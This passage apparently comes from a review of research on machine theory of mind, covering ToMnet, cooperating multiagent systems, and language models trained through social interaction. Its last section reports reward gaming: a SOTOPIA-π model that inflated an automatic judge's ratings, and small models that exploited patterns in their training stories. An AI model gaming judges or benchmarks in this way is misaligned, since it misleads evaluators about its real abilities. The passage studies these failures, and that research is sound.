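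A program can also learn to predict others by watching them. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network called ToMnet to observe simple agents in a grid and predict what they would do. One part of the network summarises an agent's past behaviour, another summarises its actions so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. Although the researchers did not define beliefs or desires for the network, it learned that if an object moved while an agent could not see it, the agent would go to the old location, as Sally does.

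The researchers built in the division between an agent's lasting character and its current state of mind, but the network learned what to record in each summary. It could predict the behavior of individual agents it had never seen, but this transfer was limited to the general kinds of agents in its training. ToMnet only observed agents and did not interact with them, so its success is closer to literal than to functional theory of mind.

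In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021), Luyao Yuan and colleagues trained agents that had to act together. These agents did better in two games than agents trained without theory of mind. But the researchers had built reasoning about a partner's mental states into the method, so the training produced a way of cooperating, not theory of mind itself. Agents that train together may also develop private conventions that confuse anyone else. Experimenters can check for this by pairing agents from separate training runs.

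Cuzzolin describes two other ways to encourage such learning. One is a reinforcement-learning environment called "symmetric machine theory of mind", in which agents are more likely to succeed if they gain theory of mind. In the other, agents learn to infer the goals and beliefs behind their own behaviour, and could then apply the same method to others. Neither design guarantees that agents will learn theory of mind, because they can often earn the same reward with a simpler strategy.

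Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution more directly in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). Their agent infers what others want and how they make decisions, and it values their rewards only to the extent that it thinks they cooperate in the same way. This strategy outcompeted simpler ones, such as copying the other player's last move. It also worked when every game was different, which is good evidence of transfer to new situations. But the researchers had written the part that infers what others want, and evolution only made the strategy more common.

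### Training language models on social interaction

A language model that improves after playing with copies of itself may have gained a new ability, or it may only be using an old one more often. To tell which, an experimenter could first measure how well the original model plays when given good instructions, and then test the trained model with unfamiliar partners in a different game.

Rewards can also teach habits much simpler than theory of mind. Park and colleagues' coordinator learned to question every participant, and Maini and colleagues' model learned to repeat a guess.

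An agent rewarded by a judge may learn to get higher ratings without improving as much at the task itself. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), Ruiyi Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that a language model had rated highly, including some of the trained model's own. According to the automatic ratings, it became about as good as GPT-4 at achieving its social goals, but comparison with human ratings showed that the automatic judge overestimated models trained this way.

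Stories with known answers avoid the problem of a lenient judge but bring back the problem of shortcuts. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam (2025) trained small language models on combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. The models improved on the kinds of stories they had practised but not on unfamiliar tests, and with longer training they increasingly exploited patterns in the training stories. Larger models might learn something more general, but a higher score on the practised stories would not be enough to show it.
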